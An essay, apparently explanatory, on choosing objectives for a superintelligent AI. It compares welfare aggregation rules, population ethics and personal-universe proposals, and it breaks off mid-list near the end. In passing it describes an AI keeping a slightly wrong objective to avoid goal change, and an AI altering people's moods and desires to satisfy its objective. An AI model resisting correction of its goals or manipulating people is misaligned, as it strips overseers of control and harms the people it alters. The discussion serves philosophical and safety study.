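# Choosing objectives for a superintelligent AI: individual welfare versus civilisation-scale end states

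## The two kinds of objective

An AI's objective is the standard by which it ranks possible outcomes and chooses between actions. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in practically every field, and philosophers and AI researchers have discussed what objective one should have for more than twenty years. Two kinds of answer keep coming up. An *individual-welfare objective* aims for the highest possible welfare for each member of a stated group, where welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. An *end-state objective* ranks courses of action by the long-run condition of civilisation they lead to.

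Both kinds of objective favour curing diseases and preventing wars, so it takes a somewhat contrived case to show where they differ. Suppose a government can switch on a superintelligence today or after ten more years of safety work. The chance that the system kills everyone is 5% if the government starts it today and 4% if it waits. If all goes well, the system ends nearly all death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the risks of AI against the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day. At that rate, about 620 million people would die during the ten-year delay.

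For the eight billion people alive now, launching today means 400 million expected deaths (5% of eight billion). Waiting ten years means the 620 million deaths in that time plus 4% of those who are left, or about 915 million in total. An individual-welfare objective for people alive today therefore favours launching. Both calculations are correct, but an end-state objective favours waiting because it raises the chance of having a future at all from 95% to 96%. Under that objective, a ten-year delay is negligible for a civilisation that might last for millions of years, and the extra deaths matter only if they change where civilisation ends up.

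### Why the wording matters

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) does not count the chess computer Deep Blue as a superintelligence, because it is good at only one thing. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might have no rival, and that it could bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it, whether its goal was silly or wise. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

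The paperclip example is vivid but a little too easy, since nobody would ask for paperclips. A more awkward failure on Bostrom's list is a "false utopia", a state of affairs that looks desirable today but in which something essential to human flourishing has been permanently lost. A sensible-sounding objective can lead there because a superintelligence has far more ways to satisfy it than a weak optimiser, whose few options are mostly harmless. If a housing office's software is given the objective of raising tenants' reported satisfaction, it will probably schedule repairs sooner. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation. With that technology, the easiest way to meet the same objective is to alter the tenants.

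A bad choice of objective may also be hard to take back. An agent that wants X will usually see that turning itself into an agent that wants Y makes X less likely, so it has a reason not to change. Bostrom found this reassuring, because an AI that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly, but an AI that starts out with a slightly wrong objective has the same reason to keep it.

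### What welfare is

Philosophers use "welfare" or "well-being" for what is good *for* a person in itself, not just as a means to something else. Welfare can be negative, as when someone is in such terrible, unending agony that their life is worse for them than no life at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry divides theories of welfare into three standard families. The implications of each change when a superintelligence applies it.

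Hedonism identifies welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. By that measure, a barely sentient oyster with one faint pleasure would, given a long enough life, be better off than a fulfilled human who lives to eighty. Some hedonists accept this odd conclusion. The better-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace while you lay plugged in without knowing it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. A superintelligence with a hedonist objective would have reason to build such machines. If its objective concerned the end state rather than existing people, it would instead have reason to make hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much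 pleasure as possible from given resources.

Desire theories identify welfare with getting what one wants. The person in the machine wanted to write a novel and has not written one, so desire theorists can explain what went wrong. Economists came to favour these theories because choices reveal preferences, while pleasures are hard to measure and even harder to compare between people. But desires can be manufactured. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning, and the supply is free and never runs out. If welfare is simply the sum of satisfied desires, taking up the drug makes a life better. An AI that can shape human motivation could similarly create strong, easily satisfied desires in everyone. Desire theorists can respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a fully informed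 person would have. However, John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and still wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the best life for her.

Objective list theories name goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit a person apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. Critics find this elitist. With a superintelligence in charge, the more practical worry is that it would give people lives that are meant to be good for them but that they never asked for. But autonomy can be on the list, and a theory of welfare doesn't by itself permit anyone to enforce it. Someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still support a strict ban on interfering in other people's lives.

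### The definitions in symbols

Number the people in the group from 1 to $n$, and write $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$ for their welfare over their whole lives. Zero stands for a life that is neither better nor worse for the person than no life, and negative numbers for lives that are worse than none. (This already assumes that one person's welfare and another's fit on a common scale, which is a large assumption.) An individual-welfare objective gives an outcome $x$ the value

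$$V_{\text{ind}}(x) = f(w_1(x), \dots, w_n(x)).$$

Here $f$ is an aggregation rule, a rule that turns many people's welfare levels into one ranking of outcomes. The objective needs one because what is best for one person is often not best for the next. An end-state objective gives the same outcome the value

$$V_{\text{end}}(x) = g(c(x)),$$

where $c(x)$ is the condition that civilisation settles into in the long run and $g$ is some judgement of how good that condition is.

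The two kinds of objective differ in which options they rank equally. An individual-welfare objective ranks two outcomes equally if everyone in the group fares equally well in both, even if one leads to a flourishing galactic civilisation and the other to an empty planet after the last member of the group has died. An end-state objective ranks two courses of action equally if they lead to the same long-run condition, even if one involves a famine along the way.

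No AI knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so it has to account for uncertainty under either objective. The standard method is to maximise expected value. For each action, the AI multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability given that action and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

$$EV(a) = \sum_x p(x \mid a)\, V(x)$$

The 400 million expected deaths in the launch case are a sum of this kind, with deaths in place of value.

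### Three separate questions

People who argue about the two objectives often dispute three questions at once: what has value (persons or the world), when it counts (along the way or in the long run), and who counts (people already alive or whoever comes to exist). Answering one does not settle the others.

What we count as valuable depends on how we understand the difference between "good" and "good for". A world might contain a single beautiful Vermeer and nobody to look at it. If that world has any value, the value isn't good for anyone. A world containing one person with a happy life has a different sort of value, because the life is good for the person living it. The philosopher G. E. Moore denied that "good for" was a separate notion. He held that calling pleasure "my good" can only mean that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that I have it. Someone who agrees with Moore will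 find it natural to think of people's lives as part of what makes a world good, while someone who disagrees may doubt that worlds are the right thing to rank at all.

In his paper on timing, Bostrom distinguishes two perspectives on who counts. The person-affecting perspective covers the interests of existing people, while the impersonal perspective also includes all the generations that may or may not come to exist depending on present choices. He adopts the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "impersonal" differently, to describe value that is not value for anybody, such as the value of the Vermeer world. In Bostrom's paper, the word describes the inclusion of future people, whose lives would be as good *for them* as present lives are for present people. A reader who confuses the two meanings will wrongly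 conclude that caring about future generations means caring about something other than people.

Once the questions are apart, more than two objectives come into view.

| Objective | What has value | When it counts | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, good lives for everyone alive today | Persons | Throughout each life | People already here |
| The greatest sum of welfare over all of history | Persons | At all times | Whoever comes to exist |
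| Good lives for the members of the civilisation that finally results | Persons | In the long run | Whoever exists then |
| A final civilisation rich in knowledge and art | The world | In the long run | No one in particular |

The top row is an individual-welfare objective and the bottom two are end-state objectives. The greatest sum of welfare is harder to place.

### The total view

The total view holds that the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of welfare, whoever has it. There is nothing in the sum except individual lives. It has the form of $V_{\text{ind}}$, with addition for $f$ and with everyone who ever lives as the group. Yet an AI that followed it would behave, most of the time, as if it had an end-state objective. To see why, split the sum in two:

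$$V = \sum_{\text{alive now}} w_i \; + \sum_{\text{yet to exist}} w_j$$

In the example of the government with its superintelligence, launching today saves 515 million more of the people now alive than waiting does (915 million minus 400 million), but waiting adds one percentage point to the chance that there is a future. If that future would contain $N$ lives, and every life saved or created counts the same, waiting is better when $0.01 \times N$ is greater than 515 million, or when $N$ is above about 52 billion. A steady population of eight billion people who each live for eighty years reaches that number in a little over five centuries. If civilisation might last much longer than that, or spread beyond the Earth, the effect on people alive now becomes negligible by comparison. With a quadrillion future lives at stake, raising the chance of survival by a hundredth of a percentage point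 is worth a hundred billion lives, more than twelve times the present population.

The total view still differs from a pure end-state objective. If two routes lead to the same long-run condition and one passes through a famine, the total view ranks the route without the famine higher, while a pure end-state objective ranks the two equally. But exact ties are rare, and if the routes differ even slightly in their chances of a good future, that difference will usually determine which one the total view ranks higher. Most of the disagreement between the total view and care for present people is therefore about who counts. That question belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Some rival views in that field give the second sum less weight or none.

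### Where present models get their values

All of this treats the objective as something a designer writes down, as Bostrom did in 2003 when he recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit goal structure with a clearly identified top goal. Nobody builds today's leading models that way, and none of the code involved contains $f$ or $g$. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that AI assistants "aren't programmed like normal software" but emerge from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict how a piece of text continues, and in doing so learns to simulate the sorts of people who appear in text. Post-training then shapes one character, the Assistant, by encouraging some of its responses and suppressing others.

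*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in prose the values that Anthropic hopes its Claude models will have, and Anthropic trains the models on it. Anthropic wants Claude to care about both the long-term flourishing of the user it is talking to and humanity as a whole, but the document gives no formula for trading one off against the other. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules. For now, it also wants Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its broader ethical principles, because training is still far from perfect and a given model could unintentionally end up with harmful values.

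In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. But they warn against systems that treat well-being as "a single objective to maximize", because people should direct their own lives. They also point out that even if developers specify the right objective, a model may learn a different one that correlated with it during training.

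For such systems, the two objectives serve as descriptions rather than instructions. One can look at which outcomes a model favours and ask which objective, if either, fits them. An experiment from September 2026 comes close to doing this, though its full results are less clear-cut than its headline finding.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) finetuned models (trained finished models a little further) on 6,000 short stories in which one character argues a moral position to another. Half of these advocates are longtermists, who hold that future people matter as much as people alive today and that reducing long-term risks to civilisation should be among our highest priorities. The other half are neartermists, who put present people and present harms first. Small details, such as an old Yale sweatshirt or a cup with the Wichita State logo, link each advocate to a university. The researchers made three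 versions of the dataset that differ only in the university names. In one the longtermists come from elite universities, in another the neartermists do, and in the baseline the names are random. Each model then answered 16 open questions about moral priorities and chose between 24 pairs of fictional charities, for instance malaria bednets against surveillance for new pathogens. The researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and repeated the experiment on the newer Kimi-K2.6.

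| Future-focused share | GPT-4.1, open questions | GPT-4.1, charities | Kimi-K2.6, open questions | Kimi-K2.6, charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 25.2% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Random universities | 27.5% | 69.2% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| Elite longtermists | 54.8% | 71.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Elite neartermists | 21.1% | 44.8% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

The main finding is that models move towards the opinions of the elite characters. The comparison between the bottom two rows supports this in every column, with differences of 13 to 34 percentage points, a large effect for a detail as small as a sweatshirt. The researchers think that the Assistant picks up traits from characters who resemble it, and that models somehow represent the Assistant as an elite-university type.

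The version with elite neartermists did not make Kimi-K2.6 any more neartermist than the version with random universities did, and its answers on the charities were five points more future-focused. The random version gives both sides equal space, yet it raised the future-focused share by 38 to 53 points in three of the four columns, more than swapping the universities changed it in any of them. It took GPT-4.1 from 16% to 69% on the charities while barely changing its answers to the open questions. *Story Imprinting* reports similar side effects from neutral stories but does not fully explain them. A model whose professed views barely change while its choices shift by fifty points does not look much like a system with one settled objective. However, these datasets were small and artificial, and ordinary training would mix such stories with much other material.

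The labels also don't correspond exactly to the two objectives. Some of the open questions are about whether future people count, while others are about whether anyone can predict the distant future or whether longtermist policy is democratic. A model that gave future people full weight but rated long-range forecasts as worthless would get a neartermist label on the forecasting question.

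## Turning many people's welfare into one objective

"Make each person's life go as well as possible" is not yet an objective, because the outcome that is best for one person may not be best for another. Suppose an AI must choose between three outcomes that affect only Ann, Bob and Cleo. In Even, each has a welfare of 10. In Peak, Ann has 40 and the other two have 4 each. In Mixed, Ann has 12, Bob has 11 and Cleo has 9. Ann does best in Peak, Bob in Mixed and Cleo in Even.

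The least controversial place to start is the Pareto principle: if an outcome is better for someone and worse for no one, it is better. This rules out waste. If the AI could raise Cleo to 10 in Mixed without making anyone else worse off, it should. But the principle doesn't rank Even, Peak and Mixed against each other, since every switch between them makes someone worse off. Agreement is even less likely in larger groups. If each person is as likely to gain as to lose from a switch, independently of everyone else, the chance that they all gain or all lose is one in four for three people and about one in 500,000 for twenty.

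A designer could leave gaps in the ranking of outcomes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. Someone who can't choose between two outcomes may be torn between them rather than think them equally good, and a partial ranking can represent that. But it is unclear what the AI should do when it reaches a gap. Eckersley's options include doing nothing, asking a human and choosing at random, and Eckersley admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing would still affect Ann, Bob and Cleo.

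### Sums, minimums and priority

An aggregation rule fills the gaps. The simplest one adds up everyone's welfare:

$$V_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)$$

With a fixed population, the average gives the same ranking as the sum. (They come apart when an AI can create people, which is a matter for population ethics.) The worst-off-first rule looks only at the lowest welfare level:

$$V_{\text{min}}(x) = \min_i w_i(x)$$

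If two outcomes tie, the rule compares the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) called a principle of this form the "lexical difference principle". He meant it for the basic institutions of a society, and he compared people's positions by their rights, opportunities, income and wealth, not by how well their lives go. Applying it to welfare therefore adapts his principle.

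Prioritarians add up everyone's welfare too, but they first apply a function $g$ that gives extra weight to the worse off:

$$V_{\text{pri}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(w_i(x))$$

The function $g$ always rises with welfare, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Square roots and logarithms both have this shape.

| Outcome | Ann, Bob, Cleo | Sum | Lowest | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
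|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 10 | 9.49 | 6.91 |
| Peak | 40, 4, 4 | 48 | 4 | 10.32 | 6.46 |
| Mixed | 12, 11, 9 | 32 | 9 | 9.78 | 7.08 |

Peak ranks first under the sum, Even under the worst-off-first rule and Mixed under the sum of logarithms. With logarithms, a little extra welfare for Bob at 4 counts ten times as much as the same amount for Ann at 40. With square roots it counts only about three times as much, and Peak ranks first again. A more sharply curved function, $g(w) = 1 - e^{-w}$, puts Even narrowly ahead of Mixed. Many different objectives give priority to the worse off, so a designer who chooses this approach still has to decide how much priority to give.

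The sum of logarithms also depends on where zero lies on the welfare scale. If all nine numbers in the example were 100 higher, Peak would have the highest sum of logarithms, even though the differences between people would be the same. And because the logarithm falls without limit as welfare approaches zero, one person close enough to zero would take priority over everyone else. Ranking by the plain sum doesn't depend on the zero point as long as the population is fixed, but it requires a common unit for everyone's gains and losses. The worst-off-first rule requires the least measurement because, as Rawls pointed out, one only has to identify who is worst off, not by how much.

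Chappell and Meissner (2023) point out in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that the rule, taken literally, would have us give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth rather than prevent a nuclear war that would start after that person's death.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that the sum is more than one option among several. His aggregation theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with different probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises for a fixed population:

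1. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall obeys expected utility theory. In other words, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, and rank lotteries by the expected value of that number.
2. Each person's ranking of lotteries, as better or worse for that person, obeys expected utility theory too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto principle applied before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.

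It follows that the overall value of a lottery $p$ is a sum of individual expected utilities:

$$EU(p) = \sum_i \sum_x p(x)\, u_i(x)$$

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Consider two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has a 50% chance of their favourite in either toss, so by the Pareto premise the tosses are equally good. By the first premise, each toss is worth the average of its two results:

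$$\tfrac12 V(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{coconut, coconut}) = \tfrac12 V(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

Set the value of two coconuts to zero and double both sides:

$$V(\text{apple, strawberry}) = V(\text{apple, coconut}) + V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

Only Ann's fruit varies in the first term on the right, and only Bob's in the second, so by the Pareto premise Ann's term has to follow her ranking and Bob's has to follow his. The value of the pair is therefore Ann's utility plus Bob's, each multiplied by some weight. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. To make them equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which it makes no difference who has which level of welfare.

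People who think equality is good in itself reject the Pareto premise. In the coin-toss example, the "together" toss always leaves Ann and Bob equally fortunate, while the "apart" toss always leaves only one of them with a coconut. An egalitarian will prefer the "together" toss, even though neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to.

Other critics reject the first premise. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond considered cases in which only one of two people, Ann or Bob, can have some good. Tossing a coin for it seems better than giving it to Ann, because Bob gets a chance. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because if giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, tossing a coin can't be better than either. Fewer of Harsanyi's critics dispute the second premise, though some philosophers doubt that rationality requires anyone to follow expected utility theory.

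Amartya Sen's objection applies even if all three premises are true. Harsanyi's utilities represent how good various gambles are for a person, but the theorem doesn't show that they measure amounts of welfare. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, adding up utilities is the same as the square-root version of priority to the worse off. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) describe how economists first acclaimed Harsanyi's results as pathbreaking, and how Sen then dismissed them as hardly relevant to utilitarianism.

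Greaves thinks this is mostly a dispute about words. If one box is "twice the size" of another, that could mean twice the height or twice the volume, and "twice the welfare" may have been just as vague before anyone proposed a way to measure it. In that case Harsanyi was free to measure welfare by utility. This answer will not satisfy someone who thinks welfare already has a definite quantity, such as the intensity of pleasure multiplied by its duration.

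Even on Sen's reading, the theorem ties attitudes to inequality to attitudes to risk, which matters for an AI that maximises expected value. Suppose it can give everyone a welfare of 10 for certain, or give each person a 50% chance of 20 and a 50% chance of 4. If a gamble with a higher average is better for a person, this one is better for everyone, because its average is 12. An AI that adds up the logarithms of people's welfare would still turn it down. A prioritarian can defend this by rejecting the Pareto premise, or by saying that caution about welfare is also good for each person. The second reply fits Harsanyi's premises, but it makes priority to the worse off depend on how much risk is good for people.

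### The separateness of persons

Rawls thought that adding up people's welfare takes a kind of reasoning that suits only a single person and applies it to a whole society. A person can sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the person who endures the hour is also the one who benefits. In the move from Even to Peak, Ann benefits while Bob and Cleo are made worse off. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

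Nozick similarly objected that the person who loses has only one life and gets nothing in return for the sacrifice. The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) explains that he understood rights as "moral side constraints" on what we may do. On this view, some ways of treating Bob are forbidden even if they would increase the total.

However, the objection that losses go uncompensated would rule out too much. Chappell and Meissner reply that the people who need help also have only one life each, and that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help the poor already accepts uncompensated costs. The worst-off-first rule imposes them too. Moving from Peak to Even takes 30 from Ann to give Bob and Cleo 6 each, and Ann gets nothing back. Weighing one person's loss against another's gain also doesn't require treating society as a single being. In *Reading Nozick* (1981), Thomas Nagel calls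 that a "silly idea". He argues that one needs only the common belief that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one.

Another version of the objection is that summing welfare makes people replaceable. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell imagines Connie, who has two poison victims in front of her and enough antidote for one. Since total welfare will be the same whichever one she saves, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Her indifference is clearly a mistake, which Chappell attributes to treating total welfare as the only thing of value. A utilitarian can instead value each victim's welfare separately and equally, and then the right response is to feel torn.

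This is the best reply to the charge of replaceability, but it changes only Connie's attitude. Two AIs, one valuing the total and the other valuing each person separately with equal weight, would make the same choices. If Bob objects to what happens to him in Peak, the reply doesn't help him. He would need a side constraint or a different aggregation rule.

Some critics go further and deny that many small benefits can add up to outweigh one large one. In T. M. Scanlon's example, Jones is in severe pain in the transmitter room of a television station, and freeing him means interrupting a football match. It seems right to free him however many people are watching. But Derek Parfit showed that following such a principle repeatedly can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that we should always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute. If a community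 of just over a million people follows this rule once for each member, everyone gains a year. If it gave the extra minute to all the others each time instead, everyone would gain about a million minutes, or roughly two years. A superintelligence could make such choices millions of times a day, so it would have to add up small benefits in some way unless it could avoid the conflicts altogether, for instance by giving people separate worlds.

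### The utility monster

Nozick also imagined a "utility monster", a being that always gains far more welfare from resources than others lose by giving them up. Maximising the sum would require sacrificing everyone else to the monster. Ann in Peak is a much milder case. Most priority rules still allow such sacrifices, but only for larger gains. If Bob and Cleo stay at 4, Ann's welfare must exceed 22 for her outcome to have a higher sum than Even, and 62.5 for it to have a higher sum of logarithms. With the function $1 - e^{-w}$, which never rises above 1, no gain to Ann would be enough.

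Parfit doubted that the utility monster makes sense, since nobody can imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life. Chappell adds in *Negative Utility Monsters* that imagining a very long life doesn't obviously solve this problem. It seems foolish to give up fifty more good years for a coin toss between a hundred more and instant death, which suggests that a hundred good years are worth less than twice as much as fifty.

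Suffering has no such ceiling, so Chappell imagines a monster in constant agony. The resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. When nobody owns the resources yet, giving them all to the monster seems right, even though one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's. If so, people probably object to Nozick's monster because it is already well off, which is a reason to give priority to the worse off, not to stop adding welfare up. This seems the strongest reply, but prioritarianism could itself justify greatly harming everyone else to give a sufficiently miserable being the slightest relief. The claim that the original monster is unimaginable may also turn out to be wrong. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineers could build minds that get far more welfare from resources than humans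 do.

### Changing people instead of their circumstances

All these rules take welfare levels as given. A superintelligence could raise those levels by improving people's circumstances, but it could also change what people want or feel, like the housing software that alters the tenants. If it changed only what people report, their welfare would stay the same, and better measurement could in principle detect this. The problem is harder if the theory of welfare itself implies that the altered people are better off. No aggregation rule helps in that case, and if the theory implies that everyone is better off, even the Pareto principle favours the alteration.

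On hedonism, changing how people feel is an efficient way to benefit them. The standard objection is Nozick's experience machine. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) also asked whether a better machine would do. A "transformation machine" could make you brave or kind before you plugged in, and a "result machine" could produce whatever results you would have produced in the world. He thought both would still be living our lives for us. In a later discussion, he described a man who feels wonderful because he never finds out that his friends only pretend to admire his work and his children secretly detest him. Few parents would wish this life for their child, even though it involves no machine. A hedonist who insists that the man lacks nothing that matters cannot object to an AI that gives everyone such a life.

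Even for hedonists, personal identity limits how far an AI should change people's minds to make them happier. An individual-welfare objective is about particular people, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to the human mind could destroy personal identity. If Bob doesn't survive the change, replacing him with a blissful being doesn't benefit him. But an AI could make people much more content before it reached that point.

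Desire theorists can object that the machine doesn't give people what they want, but an AI could change their desires first, as with Parfit's drug. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds designed to want things that are trivially easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. In a less bizarre case, Bob wants to be a surgeon, which would take ten years of training with an even chance of failure. An AI could make him want the job he already has instead.

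People sometimes come to want only what they can get, which philosophers call having *adaptive preferences*. Someone who has grown up without schooling or political rights may sincerely not want them. A desire theorist who takes such preferences at face value has to conclude that the deprivation does little harm. People's preferences usually adapt because they lack options, but an AI could cause the same change on purpose because changing Bob takes fewer resources than training him.

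One remedy is to judge outcomes by the desires people had before the AI intervened. By that standard, Bob is worse off if he never becomes a surgeon, however happy he is in his job. But people's desires can change for good reasons, and this standard would hold a fifty-year-old to the ambitions he had as a teenager. It would also take existing adaptive preferences as the baseline, so the person without schooling would still get none. Another remedy is to count only desires that people endorse on reflection. Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could build both a desire and its endorsement into a digital mind, and an AI able to rewrite Bob's ambitions could presumably make him approve of the new ones too.

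A more promising test is based on how a desire arose. It could exclude desires that the AI created because they were easy to satisfy, while allowing those that came from learning or experience. But a superintelligence involved in everyone's education would influence nearly all desires, and it could foresee the effects. Teaching a child to read changes what the child will want, yet few people would call that manipulation. The test therefore needs an account of which kinds of influence are acceptable, and desire satisfaction alone can't provide one.

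Nozick rejected the desire theorist's defence. He held that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. If he is right, an AI that first makes people want the machine and then plugs them in does not benefit them.

Objective list theories can be compatible with his view. If knowledge and friendship are good for people, an AI can't provide them by making people feel knowledgeable or loved. Similarly, if the value of achievement comes from exercising our own practical reason, a result machine can't provide it, because the machine would do the work for us. But an AI could manipulate people into having the goods on the list. It could give Cleo a passion for mathematics that she never asked for, and she would prove real theorems. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might consist of parts such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a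 shared history, which digital minds could combine far more efficiently than humans do. An AI could try to combine the same parts for people by assigning each of them a perfectly loyal companion.

Adding autonomy to the list gives the AI a reason against these interventions, but if autonomy is one good among several, enough knowledge or achievement can outweigh it. To rule the interventions out whatever the gains, a designer would have to forbid certain ways of influencing people outright, as a side constraint of the kind Nozick defended.

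## Giving each person their own AI or their own world

An AI needs an aggregation rule because people have to share an outcome. If Ann, Bob and Cleo could each have the world that is best for them, nobody would have to weigh Ann's gain against Bob's loss. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes giving each person a separate simulated world for this purpose. Meta's short essay *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) makes a less drastic proposal, in which people stay in the same world but each direct their own superintelligence.

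### Individual simulated universes

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, divides the task of aligning an AI with humanity into three problems: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that someone will solve the first, and he leaves aside how a computer would represent those values. These assumptions are generous, since they also rule out AIs that grant a wish literally and ruin the person's life. He focuses on the second problem. He thinks it is probably impossible to combine everyone's values without sacrificing some people's interests, so he suggests not combining them.

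Each person would instead get an *individual simulated universe*. A superintelligence would run it and keep adjusting it to what that person would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody inside could tell it from physical reality. People could live there as software copies, which are easier to back up and upgrade. They could also keep their biological bodies, with robots looking after them, which makes it more certain that they remain the same people. They could be allowed to undo decisions they regret. Some people want danger and hard work, so a universe wouldn't have to be pleasant, and the AI could set the difficulty as a well-designed video game does.

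In the early days of the technology, the AI might not know well enough what people want, so people might have to describe it very precisely. Yampolskiy quotes a request for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, a defunct attempt to write wishes that can't go wrong. The request is more than 200 words long, allows at most ten consecutive days of illness and specifies which definition of a year applies, but he considers it far from foolproof.

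He also concedes that the finished system would have limits. Some people would want to stop others from living as they choose, and might try to sabotage other universes or physical reality itself. Living in a "fake" world might harm people psychologically even if they could never tell. Measuring how well a universe suits its owner would be hard, and any such measure would be easy to abuse.

The most serious limit is that another superintelligence would have to look after physical reality and divide resources among the universes. If Ann's universe runs on more computers, fewer are left for Bob's. The AI in charge of the computers therefore needs a rule for comparing Ann's gain with Bob's loss, and separate universes were supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

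Yampolskiy sees an advantage in giving each person their own universe: if the AI running one fails, the damage stays inside it. That is plausible if the fault is unique to that universe. But if the same kind of AI ran eight billion universes, a flaw in its design could harm everyone at once.

### Friends, subjects and simulated people

Suppose Ann most wants to stay friends with Bob. Her universe could contain a perfect imitation of him. Yampolskiy thinks people should probably forget that their world is simulated, in which case she would never find out. According to hedonism, she would lose nothing. According to a desire theory, her wish is about Bob himself, so the imitation doesn't fulfil it. She is much like Nozick's man whose friends only pretend to admire his work.

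Yampolskiy answers that people could share a universe if they come to accept a common set of values. The shared universe would fit each of them a little less well, and each would have a "divorce" option. This seems fine for couples and small groups of friends, though they would still have to combine their values. But Bob has friends Ann has never met, and they have friends too. If people were linked at random to an average of four others each, about 98% of them would belong to a single connected group. Real friendships are much more clustered, though, and people could visit each other's universes instead of sharing one. Visits would still need rules about what a guest may do. The forgetting also makes the divorce option hard to use, since someone who doesn't know that other universes exist can't ask to leave for one.

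Bob may want to be a king. Yampolskiy allows this, because a personal universe doesn't have to be fair or just. Simulated subjects will do if Bob wants ceremonies and difficult decisions, but if he wants Ann and Cleo themselves to obey him, he can have his wish only at their expense. Yampolskiy claims that his proposal is better for everyone who doesn't positively value others having worlds that suit them less well, so he makes an exception for people with wishes like this.

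People who aren't tyrants can have the same problem. Cleo may want there to be no cruelty anywhere, including in worlds she will never see. A universe of her own without cruelty only appears to give her what she wants, and the AI can't prevent cruelty everywhere without interfering in Bob's kingdom.

The welfare of Bob's subjects may also matter, if they are conscious. Yampolskiy describes the other inhabitants of a universe as "philosophical zombies", beings that behave like people but experience nothing. They would have to stay convincing for a whole lifetime, under any test Bob could think of. The obvious way to do this is to simulate people in detail, but on some theories of consciousness a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person can suffer. A superintelligence might avoid the problem by playing all the roles itself without having the experiences it portrays, though nobody knows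 whether that would work.

If Bob's subjects are sentient, his fantasy is a real tyranny. Yampolskiy wants people to be free without infringing on the preferences of other sentient beings, so each subject would presumably be entitled to a universe too, which would need its own inhabitants. He also suggests that people could copy themselves at different points in their lives and give each copy a separate universe. An individual-welfare objective would then have to specify whether someone who makes a thousand copies gets a thousand shares.

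### Meta's personal superintelligence

In the 2025 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, contrasts his plan with that of others in the industry. They would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, he writes, while humanity lives "on a dole of its output". He wants people to direct it towards what they value in their own lives, though he accepts that it will raise new safety concerns. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a much longer essay from August 2026, adds a theory of why this would be safe. The argument has five steps:

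1. People hold opposed values, and there is no single correct account of the best life.
2. A single superintelligence would have to put some values above others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in democracies and markets.
4. These checks survive the arrival of superintelligence if everyone has it, but not if only a few do.
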